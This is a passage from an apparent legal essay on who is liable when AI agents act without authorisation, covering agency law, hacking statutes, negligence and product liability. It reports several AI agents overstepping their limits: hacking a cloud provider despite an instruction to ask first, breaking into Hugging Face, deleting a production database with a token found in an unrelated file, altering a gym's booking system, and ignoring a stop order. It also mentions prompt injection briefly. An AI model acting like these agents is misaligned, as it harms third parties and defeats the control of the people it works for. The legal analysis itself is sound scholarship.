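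Treating an AI system as a quasi-agent could help the company that deployed it. A principal can often escape an agreement by showing that its agent lacked authority, which is close to answering that the AI acted on its own. If the AI is a tool, the company cannot use this defence, because a tool has no authority to exceed. Courts therefore have good reason to be careful when a deployer compares its AI to a human agent.

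### Liability without the agent's intention

English law does not extend vicarious liability to AI systems, so it cannot fill the gap for deletions and break-ins, even though it does not depend on authorisation. An American court that treated an agent like an employee would have to decide which acts fall within the agent's "employment". A human employee's act falls outside when it belongs to an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve the employer. Alice's assistant hacked Z to get her into a class, so its act would probably count as serving her. If an agent diverted a company's processors to mine cryptocurrency, that might not count, though the company had just as much opportunity to restrict the agent. It is hard to see why the victim's claim should depend on whether the agent was serving its deployer.

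The analogy also requires the court to say what the AI did wrong, and many wrongs depend on what the wrongdoer intended or knew. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), by Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin of Yale Law School, starts from the premise that current AI systems do not have intentions as people do. If liability depended on intentions, a business could escape it by using software instead of a person. Ayres and Balkin would therefore judge AI by objective standards. A court could presume that the system intended the reasonably foreseeable consequences of what it did, or apply a standard that ignores intention, such as reasonable care or strict liability. The people and organisations that design, deploy and use the system would have the duty to reduce the risk.

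Ayres and Balkin give defamation as one example. In the United States, a public figure who sues over a false statement has to prove that the publisher knew it was false or was reckless about its truth. The rule protects people's freedom to discuss public affairs without too much fear of lawsuits. A program has no such freedom to protect, so Ayres and Balkin compare it to a defective product rather than a careless journalist.

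For unauthorised actions, this objective standard would spare courts the fruitless task of establishing whether the model "meant" to delete PocketOS's database. The court could instead ask whether a careful engineer would have used a token from an unrelated file to delete storage without checking what was in it, and the answer is plainly no. But that establishes only that the act fell short of the standard. It does not determine how to divide the loss among Cursor, Anthropic and PocketOS, which each designed, deployed or used the system. The approach is also less persuasive in criminal law, because the defendant would be a person or a company, not the program, and a requirement of intention protects that defendant from punishment for an accident.

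One American court has allowed a vendor to be sued as its customers' agent. Workday sells software that screens job applicants. Derek Mobley, who says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it without success, sued the company for discrimination by race, age and disability. Federal discrimination law covers an employer's agents as well as the employer. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California allowed the claims to proceed in 2024 on the theory that employers had delegated part of their hiring to Workday. In May 2025 it let the age claim go forward as a collective action for applicants aged 40 and over. As of June 2026, Frankfurt Kurnit reported no judgment on whether Workday had discriminated.

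Frankfurt Kurnit concludes from the Workday case that an AI vendor can be directly liable, along with the business that uses its product. That is correct, but the case does not make software a legal agent. Workday is a company, and a company can legally act as another's agent. The theory of liability also depends on statutes that expressly mention agents, and Mobley does not claim that the software defied its instructions. A vendor whose coding agent deletes a customer's database would be in a quite different position.

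### Hacking without a hacker

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), punishes a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm discussed the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports his argument that if "OpenAI employee" replaced "AI agent" in the published accounts of the incident, the result would read like "a criminal indictment" with a confession attached.

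The substitution matters legally because an employee can have the intention the statute requires. Under the Justice Department's policy, prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew at the time the facts that made the access unauthorised. No human at OpenAI had directed or suggested the break-in. Leonard Bailey, who used to lead the department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not consider a CFAA charge under the present statute. An old precedent gives prosecutors only limited help. According to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), a court convicted Robert Morris under the CFAA after his self-spreading program disabled much of the early internet in 1988. Morris had not meant to cause that damage, but he had deliberately released a program to enter other people's computers, and the appeal court held that intentional access was enough.

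Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at the firm Rimon, told Johnson that the first company whose agents broke out could say it had not known they could, but that nobody can say so after the second, third or fourth incident. His argument is stronger when a company runs many agents. If it runs 10,000 and each independently has a one-in-10,000 chance of breaking out, the chance that at least one will do so is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. The company then knows that a break-out is more likely than not. But it does not know which agent will break out or whose system it will enter, and the statute applies to a particular access to a particular computer, so running the agents anyway looks more like recklessness than intention. Kajunju's argument is much stronger in negligence, where knowledge of a risk is enough to call for precautions.

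Ohm thought that state negligence and product-liability claims might already apply to AI companies, as might laws against unfair or deceptive practices, but he expected "a lot of confusing case law" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). He urged Congress to consider strict liability where an agent causes physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. He also suggested amending the CFAA so that consumers could sue developers and deployers over an agent's cyberattack (LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*).

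The hearing's chair, Senator Josh Hawley, has announced a bill with Senator Chris Murphy that would impose civil and criminal penalties on developers whose agents hack others. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley's call for regulation puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, so the bill's prospects are uncertain. Meanwhile, courts will have to apply existing statutes, as in an advocacy group's suit over the Hugging Face break-in, which was filed under California's computer-access law.

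### Whose knowledge counts when software trades

Singapore's Court of Appeal faced a related problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), where no human knew about a transaction when it happened. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and failed to update some security credentials, which cut its software off from outside market prices. Another company's trading program, run by B2C2, then sold Ethereum for Bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine wanted the trades undone and relied on the doctrine of unilateral mistake, which may let a party escape a contract if the other side knew of its mistake when the contract was made.

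B2C2's program could not know anything, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge to examine. The majority examined what the programmer knew when he wrote the program. He had not known of any mistake, and the trades stood. The minority would have asked whether a reasonable trader who knew what had happened could have thought such prices were anything but a gross error. Under that test, a court judges the outcome, whether or not anyone knew about it at the time.

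The majority's rule works for B2C2's program because it was deterministic. The same input always produced the same output, so in a sense the programmer had made every trade in advance. IMDA's working group doubted that the rule would suit AI agents, which may make choices that no programmer or user contemplated. A court that examined what the programmer knew would usually find no relevant knowledge, and the company in control could disclaim the result because the agent had behaved unexpectedly. But the group also saw a drawback in the minority's approach. Businesses could be less sure that a concluded deal would stand, since its validity would depend on what a judge later considered commercially reasonable.

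For AI agents, the minority's test seems the better starting point, at least for errors as gross as this one. It resembles the objective standards of Ayres and Balkin, and a company cannot avoid meeting it by staying ignorant of what its agent is doing. However, *Quoine* was about undoing contracts, and it does not show that a court would attribute an agent's "knowledge" to a company in order to punish the company for hacking. IMDA's group thought that when an agent follows its instructions, the law can "look through" the agent to the intention of whoever gave them. But there may be no human intention to find if the agent departs from its instructions.

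### Amazon v Perplexity and the absent intruder

A user may allow an agent to act on a website whose owner forbids it. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an optional agent, the Assistant, which can shop on Amazon through the user's account. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the agent out, but Perplexity continued to let customers use it there. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and California's equivalent law.

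Amazon won at first. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that the district court granted a preliminary injunction on 9 March 2026 because Amazon had not authorised Perplexity's access, whatever the users had permitted. The court relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held in that case that a platform may shut out a third party even if users have shared their passwords with that party.

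On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction, basing its decision on how Comet works. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the browser runs on the user's computer and loads Amazon's pages as any browser would. The Assistant takes screenshots, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next, but those servers never contact Amazon's directly. The judges concluded that the user was the one accessing Amazon, with the Assistant's help. ZwillGen quotes the opinion as calling the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The claim under California law failed for the same reason.

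The court held that Perplexity was probably not accessing Amazon at all, so there was nothing for Amazon to authorise or forbid under the CFAA. It did not hold that a user's permission overrides a website's objection. Amazon can still set terms of service for its customers. The outcome might differ for an agent that logs in from the vendor's own servers, because the vendor's computers would then be contacting the website and *Power Ventures* would be a closer precedent.

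Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but the court rejected the request on 10 September 2026 and left the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case has gone back to the district court. The appeal concerned only whether Amazon was likely enough to win to justify an injunction while the case continues, so Perplexity has not yet won the lawsuit.

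Calling an AI system a tool had opposite effects for Air Canada and Perplexity. Air Canada was responsible because the chatbot was part of its website, while Perplexity was not the intruder because its Assistant was the user's tool. Both results make sense, but calling the AI a tool establishes only that some person is responsible. Techdirt likewise argues that the hard part of the Perplexity ruling is working out which person.

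The ruling also assumes that the user sent the agent where it went. Comet's users wanted to shop on Amazon. Alice was asleep when her assistant broke into Z's servers, and she had told it to ask first. If an American court applied the Ninth Circuit's reasoning to her case, it would find that the assistant, as a tool, could not be the intruder. Alice did not intend the access. If the assistant ran on her computer, as Comet does, the company that sold it to her might not have accessed Z's servers either. Z would then have no one to hold liable under the CFAA and would probably have to sue in negligence.

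## When is the firm that deployed the agent negligent?

Someone harmed by an agent's unauthorised action will usually have to sue the deployer in negligence if they have no contract with it. The court examines what the firm's people did before the agent acted: which task they gave it, what they let it access, and what safeguards they put in place. To win, the victim has to show that the firm owed them a duty of care, breached that duty, and caused a loss that is not too remote.

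### Whom the deployer has to protect

A duty is easiest to establish where the firm and the victim already have a relationship. A hospital has to treat its patients with care, and it can't hand that duty to a supplier, so lawyers call the duty non-delegable. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) reports an example from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement of July 2026, in which an NHS trust buys a diagnostic AI tool from an outside company and a defect in the tool harms a patient. The trust cannot escape liability by blaming the company. Employers have a similar duty to give their staff a safe system of work.

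People who have had no dealings with a firm find it harder to show that it owed them a duty of care. IMDA's working group agreed that carelessness over Alice's assistant could foreseeably harm the cloud provider Z. But it doubted that Company Y, which sold the assistant, was close enough to Z to owe it a duty, because Y might then owe one to the whole world. This argument is weaker for a deployer, which chooses where its agent works. A travel firm that sets an agent to work in an airline's booking system, for example, knows from the start that the agent will deal with the airline. Some members of the group thought that control over where, when and how an agent runs should itself count towards a duty.

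A negligence claim could also fail because of the kind of loss, before a court considers the deployer's precautions. English and American courts are reluctant to impose a duty to prevent pure economic loss, meaning lost money that does not follow from injury to the claimant or damage to the claimant's property. For example, an agent that takes a stranger's server offline for a day may cost the stranger a lot of money without damaging anything. The law is also unsettled on whether deleted data counts as damaged property.

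### What a precaution is worth

The best-known test of carelessness comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a Second Circuit case about a sunken barge. On 4 January 1944, men from a tug in New York Harbor adjusted the lines holding the barge *Anna C* to a pier. The lines failed, and the barge drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in it. Tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but its attendant had gone ashore the previous evening and nobody noticed the leak. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was careless to leave it unattended.

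Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the injury if it did (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

In other words, a precaution is due when it costs less than the expected loss it prevents.

Suppose a firm's coding agent could delete a database, causing a $500,000 loss (the figures here are invented). If the agent has broad credentials and the backups are stored with the original data, the chance of this is 1% a year. Narrower credentials and separate backups would cost $2,000 a year and cut the chance to 0.1%.

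- Expected loss without the precautions: 1% × $500,000 = $5,000 a year
- Expected loss with them: 0.1% × $500,000 = $500 a year
- Expected loss prevented: $4,500 a year

The firm can prevent $4,500 of expected loss by spending $2,000, so it is careless if it doesn't. Any further precaution needs its own calculation. Paying an engineer $60,000 a year to watch the agent all day would prevent only another $500 of expected loss, even if it removed all the remaining risk, so the firm could reasonably refuse.

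L covers everyone's losses, not only the firm's. If $450,000 of the $500,000 would fall on customers, the precautions would save the firm itself just $450 a year, and it might well decide not to take them. A negligence claim brings the customers' losses back into the calculation. B also includes more than the purchase price of the precautions. Hand wrote that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison", since an attendant has to go ashore sometimes. For an AI agent, the burden includes the work it can no longer do and the time people spend answering its requests. A vendor faces a similar calculation for precautions it could build into the product.

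P is the hardest figure to obtain, because nobody knows how often agents exceed their authority. In the invented example, if the precautions always cut the risk tenfold, they are worth their cost only when the risk without them is above about 0.44% a year. A court with only press reports could not tell whether the risk was 0.2% or 2%. Judges rarely do the arithmetic anyway, and English courts weigh the same considerations without a formula. The test is most useful when a precaution costs almost nothing, because a rough estimate of the risk is then enough. For instance, PocketOS could have kept its token out of the agent's reach at very little cost.

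Hand was judging the barge's owner, which was the party seeking compensation. It recovered in full for the collision damage, because the tug's men would have ignored any protest from an attendant. But it had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking, because an attendant could have called for help. A deployer that sues its vendor or cloud provider should expect a court to scrutinise its own precautions in the same way.

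The barge case also illustrates why an omission matters only if it made a difference. If its written reasoning is accurate, Alice's assistant noted her instruction to ask first and went ahead anyway. A user who had left out that instruction could therefore argue that including it would have changed nothing. That argument would not help a firm that left out a technical block, because a block works even if the agent ignores it.

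A deployer may also argue that every other firm gives its coding agents just as much access. Hand cited an 1843 decision that held a schooner's owners liable for leaving it unattended in a gale, although that was the custom in the harbour. He accepted that custom might settle the question in some situations, so common practice helps a defendant but does not guarantee a win.

### What careful deployers do now

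Guidance from 2026 is broadly consistent on how to restrain an agent, but not on which tasks to give it. IMDA's framework advises firms to consider how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone could reverse it and how much the agent decides for itself. It also says that some tasks are better left to ordinary software that follows fixed steps.

One of the framework's case studies is Dayos, an automation company that sorted its own IT support requests into three tiers. An agent handles about 60% of them, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer regularly audits a sample. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer must approve the repair. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes and releases to live systems.

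*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five security agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand, is stricter. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that advice rules out the use of agents in another of IMDA's case studies, where a private bank's agents read clients' tax documents and draft memos on the source of their wealth. The bank limits its agents to extracting, drafting and checking, and people make every decision. In a lawsuit, the claimant would cite the directorate's guidance and the bank would cite IMDA's. A judge might well conclude that reasonable firms could disagree about whether to give agents this task, and focus on the limits the bank had set.

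Avoiding AI can also be careless, at least for professionals. Mandagere reports the taskforce's example of a solicitor who fails to advise a client to consider using an AI tool to review a large volume of documents.

On permissions, both guides start from least privilege, the principle that an agent should have only the access its task requires. IMDA also suggests giving each agent its own identity, setting its permissions to expire, and never giving it more access than the person it works for. Kiro, which had its operator's permissions, seems to have met the last condition and still had too much access. A careful deployer therefore has to limit an agent's access to what the task requires, as well as to what the person is allowed.

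Access that was reasonable at launch can become excessive. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical firm that gives a purchasing agent wide access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those rights only once. An attacker who compromises a minor tool connected to the agent can then change contracts and approve payments. The firm's logs look normal because the agent's identity is genuine. In another of the directorate's scenarios, a malicious insider outside the privileged IT group gives an ordinary instruction to an agent that installs software updates, and includes a request to delete the firewall logs. The agent deletes them because its permissions allow it.

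IMDA recommends human approval before irreversible or high-stakes actions, including permanent deletions, payments and messages to outsiders. It also recommends approval for unusual behaviour, such as an agent using a system outside its normal work. This would have covered the PocketOS agent's use of a token from an unrelated file, provided that the software could detect that this was unusual.

Logs should record what the agent did and for whom it was acting. They don't prevent the first loss, but a firm without them may be worse off in court. Mandagere explains that English judges may view a claimant's evidence generously, and the defendant's critically, if the defendant's own breach made the facts hard to prove. The precedent is *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), in which a shipping company had failed to measure the noise its crew worked in. The taskforce suggests the same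 approach where an AI developer should have recorded certain inputs but did not. The reasoning applies equally to a deployer that switched off its agent's logs.

Monitoring cannot prevent every harmful action. PocketOS lost its database faster than a person could have read an alert and reacted. Monitoring works better when an agent repeats a mistake or works towards a harmful result over several hours. IMDA recommends combining monitoring with a gradual rollout and a way to take the agent offline.

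### Whether approvers catch mistakes

An approval step helps only if the approver notices what is wrong with the request. IMDA warns of alert fatigue, when constant requests wear down a person's attention, and of automation bias, the tendency to over-trust a system that has been reliable so far. Its framework gives no figures for how often approvers miss a harmful action.

The incidents of 2025 and 2026 do not provide a figure either. They are evidence that approval steps are often missing or easy to get around, but they do not show how well people respond to a clear approval request.

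Reviewers' attention is still likely to fade. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an engineer answers 200 approval requests a day and that one request in 10,000 would destroy data. The engineer would see a dangerous request about once every 50 working days. Someone who approved every request without reading it would be right 99.99% of the time, and a manager who looked only at the approval rate could not tell that person from a careful colleague.

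IMDA advises keeping approval requests short, stating the risk clearly, and tracking how often approvers refuse and how quickly they answer. A firm could go further and insert harmless test requests that a careful approver should reject. If the firm's records showed that approvers typically answered within a second, a claimant could use those records as evidence of negligence.

Requiring an employee to approve the agent's actions does not move liability away from the firm. If the employee carelessly approves a deletion, the firm can be vicariously liable. If the employee is conscientious but has far too many requests to read, the firm may be at fault for how it organised the work. Approval is therefore a poor substitute for narrow permissions and separate backups, which do not depend on an employee paying attention.

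### How guidance becomes evidence

According to Mandagere, the taskforce expects industry guidance and expert evidence to provide a "useful yardstick" for reasonable care, although neither guide binds a court. A claimant can use a guide to prove that people in the industry knew of a risk and had a precaution available, and a defendant can use one to prove that it did what informed people recommended.

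The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners published their guide on 1 May 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026). PocketOS had lost its database a week earlier, so nobody could fairly hold it to that advice, but the principle of least privilege is much older than AI agents. A court should also consider the deployer's size. A bank can afford a central register of agent identities, but the same register may be an unreasonable burden on a firm with three employees and one coding agent.

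The EU's AI Act is law, so its duties carry more weight than advice. Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk AI systems to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Commission proposed postponing them in November 2025, so a claimant would need to establish which timetable applied on the day of the incident. A broader duty to make sure that staff understand the AI they use took effect on 2 February 2025, though the Commission also proposed softening it.

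The timetable would make little difference to the incidents described earlier. The Act's high-risk category covers uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and a coding agent maintaining a car-rental company's software would normally fall outside it. Even where Article 26 applies, the Act does not give the victim a claim for compensation. SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports from the taskforce's consultation that the Act does not address private-law liability. The victim would have to sue under national law and argue that a careful deployer would have met the Act's requirements.

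### Whether anyone could have foreseen it

A deployer that failed to take a precaution may still argue that nobody could have foreseen what its agent would do. California's statute does not bar this defence. The defence has some merit, because no firm can list in advance every step its agent might take.

IMDA's working group recorded the reply that a defendant generally need not have been able to foresee the exact way in which the harm came about. A duty requires that some harm to the claimant was foreseeable, and the rule on remoteness, which excludes far-fetched consequences, requires that the type of harm was foreseeable.

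The House of Lords applied that principle in *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963). Post Office workers had left an open manhole under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy went in, a lamp fell down the hole, and an explosion burned him badly. The boy won because burns from a paraffin lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. By the same reasoning, a firm that gives an agent access to live data can foresee that the data may be lost, and it doesn't matter that the agent caused the loss in an unexpected way.

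It can be hard to separate the type of harm from the way it happened. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a worker knocked a cover into a vat of molten liquid. A splash would have been foreseeable, but the cover reacted chemically with the liquid, which erupted a minute or two later and burned a man nearby. The Court of Appeal rejected his claim, although he had been burned, like the boy in Edinburgh.

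IMDA's group discussed a trading agent that steals from other people's accounts. One member suggested that the deployer could foresee financial loss from bad trades, so the theft was merely an unusual way to cause it. This goes too far, because "financial loss" is so broad that it would cover almost anything an agent does. The theft also hurts strangers whom the firm may have had no reason to think about, rather than the clients who would lose money from bad trades.

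Another reply, from some members of the group, is that everyone who builds, deploys or uses an agent now knows that it may behave unexpectedly, and accepts that risk by giving it so much freedom. The Australian Signals Directorate has publicly warned that AI agents may pursue goals in ways their developers did not anticipate. In one of its examples, an agent told to maximise the time a server is running disables security updates to avoid restarting it.

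When IMDA published Alice's story in May 2026, the group considered it arguable that hacking a cloud provider was an abnormal escalation for a personal assistant. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes a milder real incident, which ABC News reported in August. An AI assistant changed a gym's booking system without approval so that it could reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the removal. A deployer whose booking agent now interferes with a gym's system will find it hard to call the act unimaginable.

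Knowing that something might go wrong should not be enough to make a deployer negligent, because otherwise foreseeability would no longer limit liability and deployers would in effect be strictly liable. That knowledge is better used to decide what precautions the firm should have taken. A firm that knows it cannot predict how its agent might cause harm should choose protections that work against many kinds of failure, such as separate backups. If it leaves them out and loses other people's data, the unusual way the loss happened is no excuse, because that type of harm was foreseeable. If the agent causes an entirely different type of harm, general knowledge that agents are unpredictable should not be enough to make the firm liable.

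### What the UK taskforce concluded

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce considers it "highly likely" that a developer, a deployer or both would be liable for harm caused by an AI acting autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes this passage from the taskforce's statement, written by Lavy and colleagues. Much would depend on the AI's capabilities and limitations, its level of autonomy, and the supervision it received or should have received.

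The exception refers to the kind of act, whereas *Hughes* concerns the type of harm. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) places the passage in the law of causation, where an independent act can break the link between a defendant's carelessness and the loss. For example, a criminal who stabs someone normally breaks the link between the knife's manufacturer and the injury. A child's act, even a deliberate one, usually does not break the link between an adult's carelessness and the loss. Mandagere reports that the taskforce compares autonomous AI to a child.

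A deployer could therefore lose on whether the type of harm was foreseeable and still argue that the agent's kind of act was not. The result would depend on how broadly the judge described the act. "Deleting live data without approval" has been a known risk since Replit's agent did it in July 2025, but "searching unrelated files for a token and using it to delete a storage volume" sounds much stranger. The broader description seems right, because a defendant who could choose the level of detail could make any event sound unique.

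The taskforce is more lenient when a malicious outsider misuses the AI. It considers the developer or deployer unlikely to be liable unless the AI was obviously dangerous or the firm could and should have prevented the misuse. The second exception could matter a great deal to deployers because of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. A firm that connected the agent to both its inbox and its payment system could obviously have limited the damage by restricting that access.

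The statement is not binding, although a lawyer at Pinsent Masons expects it to be highly influential. In *AA v Persons Unknown* (2019), the High Court adopted the taskforce's earlier analysis of whether cryptocurrency counts as property. However, the new passage does not settle whether the developer or the deployer should pay in a particular case.

### A new harm despite every precaution

An agent may cause loss even if nobody was careless. IMDA's group thought it possible that everyone in Alice's case had taken reasonable care and the assistant would still have hacked Z. A negligence claim fails without a breach of duty, however foreseeable the harm was. It also fails if nobody could have foreseen that type of harm. If the claim fails, English law leaves the loss with the person who suffered it ("the risk of harm lies where it falls", in the taskforce's words, as quoted by Freshfields),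 unless a contract or some form of strict liability applies.

The case for leaving the loss with the victim is that the deployer could not reasonably have done better, and making it pay would punish careful and careless firms alike. But the victim could not have done better either, and did not benefit from using the agent. IMDA's framework advises firms to decide whether the risk remaining after all their precautions is tolerable. A firm that decides it is tolerable may be accepting a risk that will fall on someone else. The working group suggested that an answer might depend on how open the companies had been about the agent's limits, who benefited from using it, and whether it was reasonable to rely on it, but did not decide how to weigh these factors.

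A claimant can also argue that the firm was negligent to use an agent at all. Mandagere lists this among the questions a court may have to consider. A court can apply Hand's test here if it treats the benefit the firm would have given up as the burden. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent saves a firm $20,000 a year compared with ordinary software. If a 0.1% yearly chance of a $500,000 loss remains, the expected loss is $500 a year and using the agent is reasonable. If the possible loss is $50 million, the expected loss is $50,000 a year and the firm should have used the ordinary software. But the calculation includes only harms that someone could have foreseen, so the victim of a truly new type of harm would have no claim in negligence against a firm that did the calculation correctly.

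## When is the vendor's design at fault?

A victim who can't prove that the deployer was careless may still have a product liability claim against the vendor, which depends on the product itself rather than on how careful the vendor's engineers were. But American and European product law both protect people from injury far better than they protect businesses from data loss, the most visible harm that coding agents have caused so far.

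### The design choices

Five choices matter most for unauthorised actions:

- Default permissions: what the agent can read, change and run before the customer adjusts any setting.
- Confirmation: whether the software stops before a destructive act until a person approves it.
- Behaviour when blocked: whether the model reports an obstacle or looks for a way around it.
- Separation: whether work on a test copy can reach live data.
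- Undo: whether someone can reverse the act, and for how long.

Companies can build all of these except behaviour when blocked into ordinary software, which is easier to test and to change than a model.

A vendor makes these choices once for all its customers, so a risk that is trivial for each of them can be large for the vendor. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100,000 customers use a coding agent and each has a 0.01% chance a year of losing $50,000 to a mistaken deletion. The expected annual loss is $5 per customer, or $500,000 in total. Keeping deleted data for two days might cost $1 per customer, or $100,000 in total, which is clearly worth it. An extra approval prompt that takes each customer ten minutes a year would cost $1 million in total if their time is worth $60 an hour. That is too much even if the prompt prevented every loss, so the design with the most approvals is not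 always the best.

### How American courts judge a design

Tech Policy Press' *From Dolls to Downloads* sorts American product claims into manufacturing defects, design defects and failures to warn. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's plan, such as a flaw in the glass of one bottle. Herbosch argues that inadequate training data should count as a manufacturing defect, which would spare the claimant having to propose a better design. This fits the definition awkwardly, because every copy of a model comes from the same training data, and a fault in every copy is normally a design defect.

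American states use two tests for design defects, sometimes in combination. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect in normal use. This test works well for simple products like kettles, whose safety people can judge without an engineer's help.

The risk-benefit test compares the dangers of the design with its advantages. The claimant usually has to propose a reasonable alternative design, one that would have reduced the harm at an acceptable cost without spoiling the product. This is close to Judge Hand's test of carelessness, so "strict" liability for a design is less strict than it sounds. California's rule is more favourable to claimants. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), its Supreme Court allowed them to use either test. Under the risk-benefit test, once the claimant shows that the design caused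 the injury, the maker must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. That would help a claimant against an AI vendor, because the vendor holds the test results.

Frankfurt Kurnit expects claimants to argue that an agent lacked guardrails, did not require approval for high-stakes actions, or was not tested against foreseeable misuse. According to National Law Review, AI developers are likely to answer that nobody can trace a model's output to a particular piece of programming, so there is no specific flaw to compare with an alternative design. This argument has some merit for the model itself. But an agent also has a harness, the software around the model, and a claimant can argue that the harness should have blocked a deletion without knowing why the model attempted it.

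A product can also be defective because the seller failed to warn of a foreseeable risk. The claimant must prove that a warning would have made a difference. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida explained in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) that, under Florida law, the claim fails if the claimant already knew the risk or did not read the warning that came with the product. Warnings also do little for people who don't use the product. If Company Y had warned Alice that her assistant might enter other people's systems, the cloud provider Z would never have seen it.

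### The PocketOS deletion, step by step

Suppose PocketOS sued Cursor, Railway and Anthropic over its deleted database, and the court treated what each company supplied as a product.

PocketOS could argue that developers expect work in staging not to affect production, and expect a token made for managing domains not to delete storage. By Crane's account, Railway's chief executive replied that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". Railway could answer that its customers are programmers, that its documentation described immediate deletion, and that an API carries out authenticated requests. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), California's Supreme Court reserved the consumer-expectations test for products that people can judge from everyday experience. A storage API is probably not one of them, so a court would most likely weigh the design's risks against its benefits.

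**A better design for Railway.** PocketOS would propose the 48-hour delay that Railway had already built for deletions through its website, so Railway could hardly call it impractical. Abdelwahab gives the best reason for the old design, which is that automated scripts that test and release code rely on the API carrying out requests immediately. This is a good argument against requiring someone to type "DELETE", which a script cannot easily do, but a weak one against a delay, because the API can still respond immediately while the data stays recoverable.

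The Tom's Hardware article *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* treats Railway's later announcement as an apparent admission of some culpability. A federal jury might never hear about the repair, because the rules of evidence bar using later improvements to prove a defect. They can be used to prove that the improvement was feasible, if the defendant disputes that. The bar doesn't apply to the delay on Railway's website, because it existed before the loss.

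PocketOS would say that Cursor should have blocked the deletion in software or required an approval that the model could not skip. Cursor could reply that the agent used a general command for sending web requests, which might fetch a weather forecast or erase a database, and that no filter can recognise every destructive request to every online service. PocketOS might then propose a narrower rule, such as requiring approval whenever the agent sends a credential it found outside the files for its task. But if PocketOS had switched approvals off, Cursor could say that it had provided the safeguard and the customer had removed it.

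Crane also cites a Cursor team member who in December 2025 acknowledged "a critical bug in Plan Mode constraint enforcement", after an agent carried on despite an order to stop. The acknowledgement is evidence that Cursor knew its limits on agents could fail, but the bug affected a different feature, so it does not show that this design was defective.

A better design would be a model that reports a login problem and waits. PocketOS would need to show that Anthropic could have trained such a model by April 2026 without making it much less useful. An experiment like the UK AI Security Institute's replay, which compared how often different Claude models attacked an outsider, could supply evidence. But a better result from a later model doesn't prove that Anthropic could have made the improvement earlier.

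**Warnings.** To argue that Railway failed to warn it, PocketOS would have to claim that a warning would have changed what it did. Crane makes that claim when he writes that PocketOS would never have stored the token had it known what the token could do. Abdelwahab's admission that the token-creation process made the widest access the easiest to choose also helps PocketOS. Railway would point to its documentation, and the parties would argue about whether a warning there is enough when the customer makes the dangerous choice on another screen. Even a prominent warning might not have reached the software that sent the deletion request, which is another reason to prefer a delay before deletion.

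PocketOS's design claim is strongest against Railway, the only one of the three companies that had no part in building the agent. Product law can support that claim if the storage service itself counts as a defective product, but the fact that Railway was well placed to prevent the loss is not enough on its own.

### Is an agent a product?

American product liability law developed around physical goods. The Restatement (Third) of Torts defines a product as tangible personal property, and includes other things when their distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible property. A coding tool that customers install resembles a traditional product more closely than a cloud service does. Railway would certainly argue that it sells a service.

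*Garcia* is the leading American decision on this question for AI. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, spent months talking to chatbots on the Character.AI app, mostly ones playing *Game of Thrones* characters. In February 2024 he killed himself moments after an exchange with one of them. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the app was a service and that its output was protected speech.

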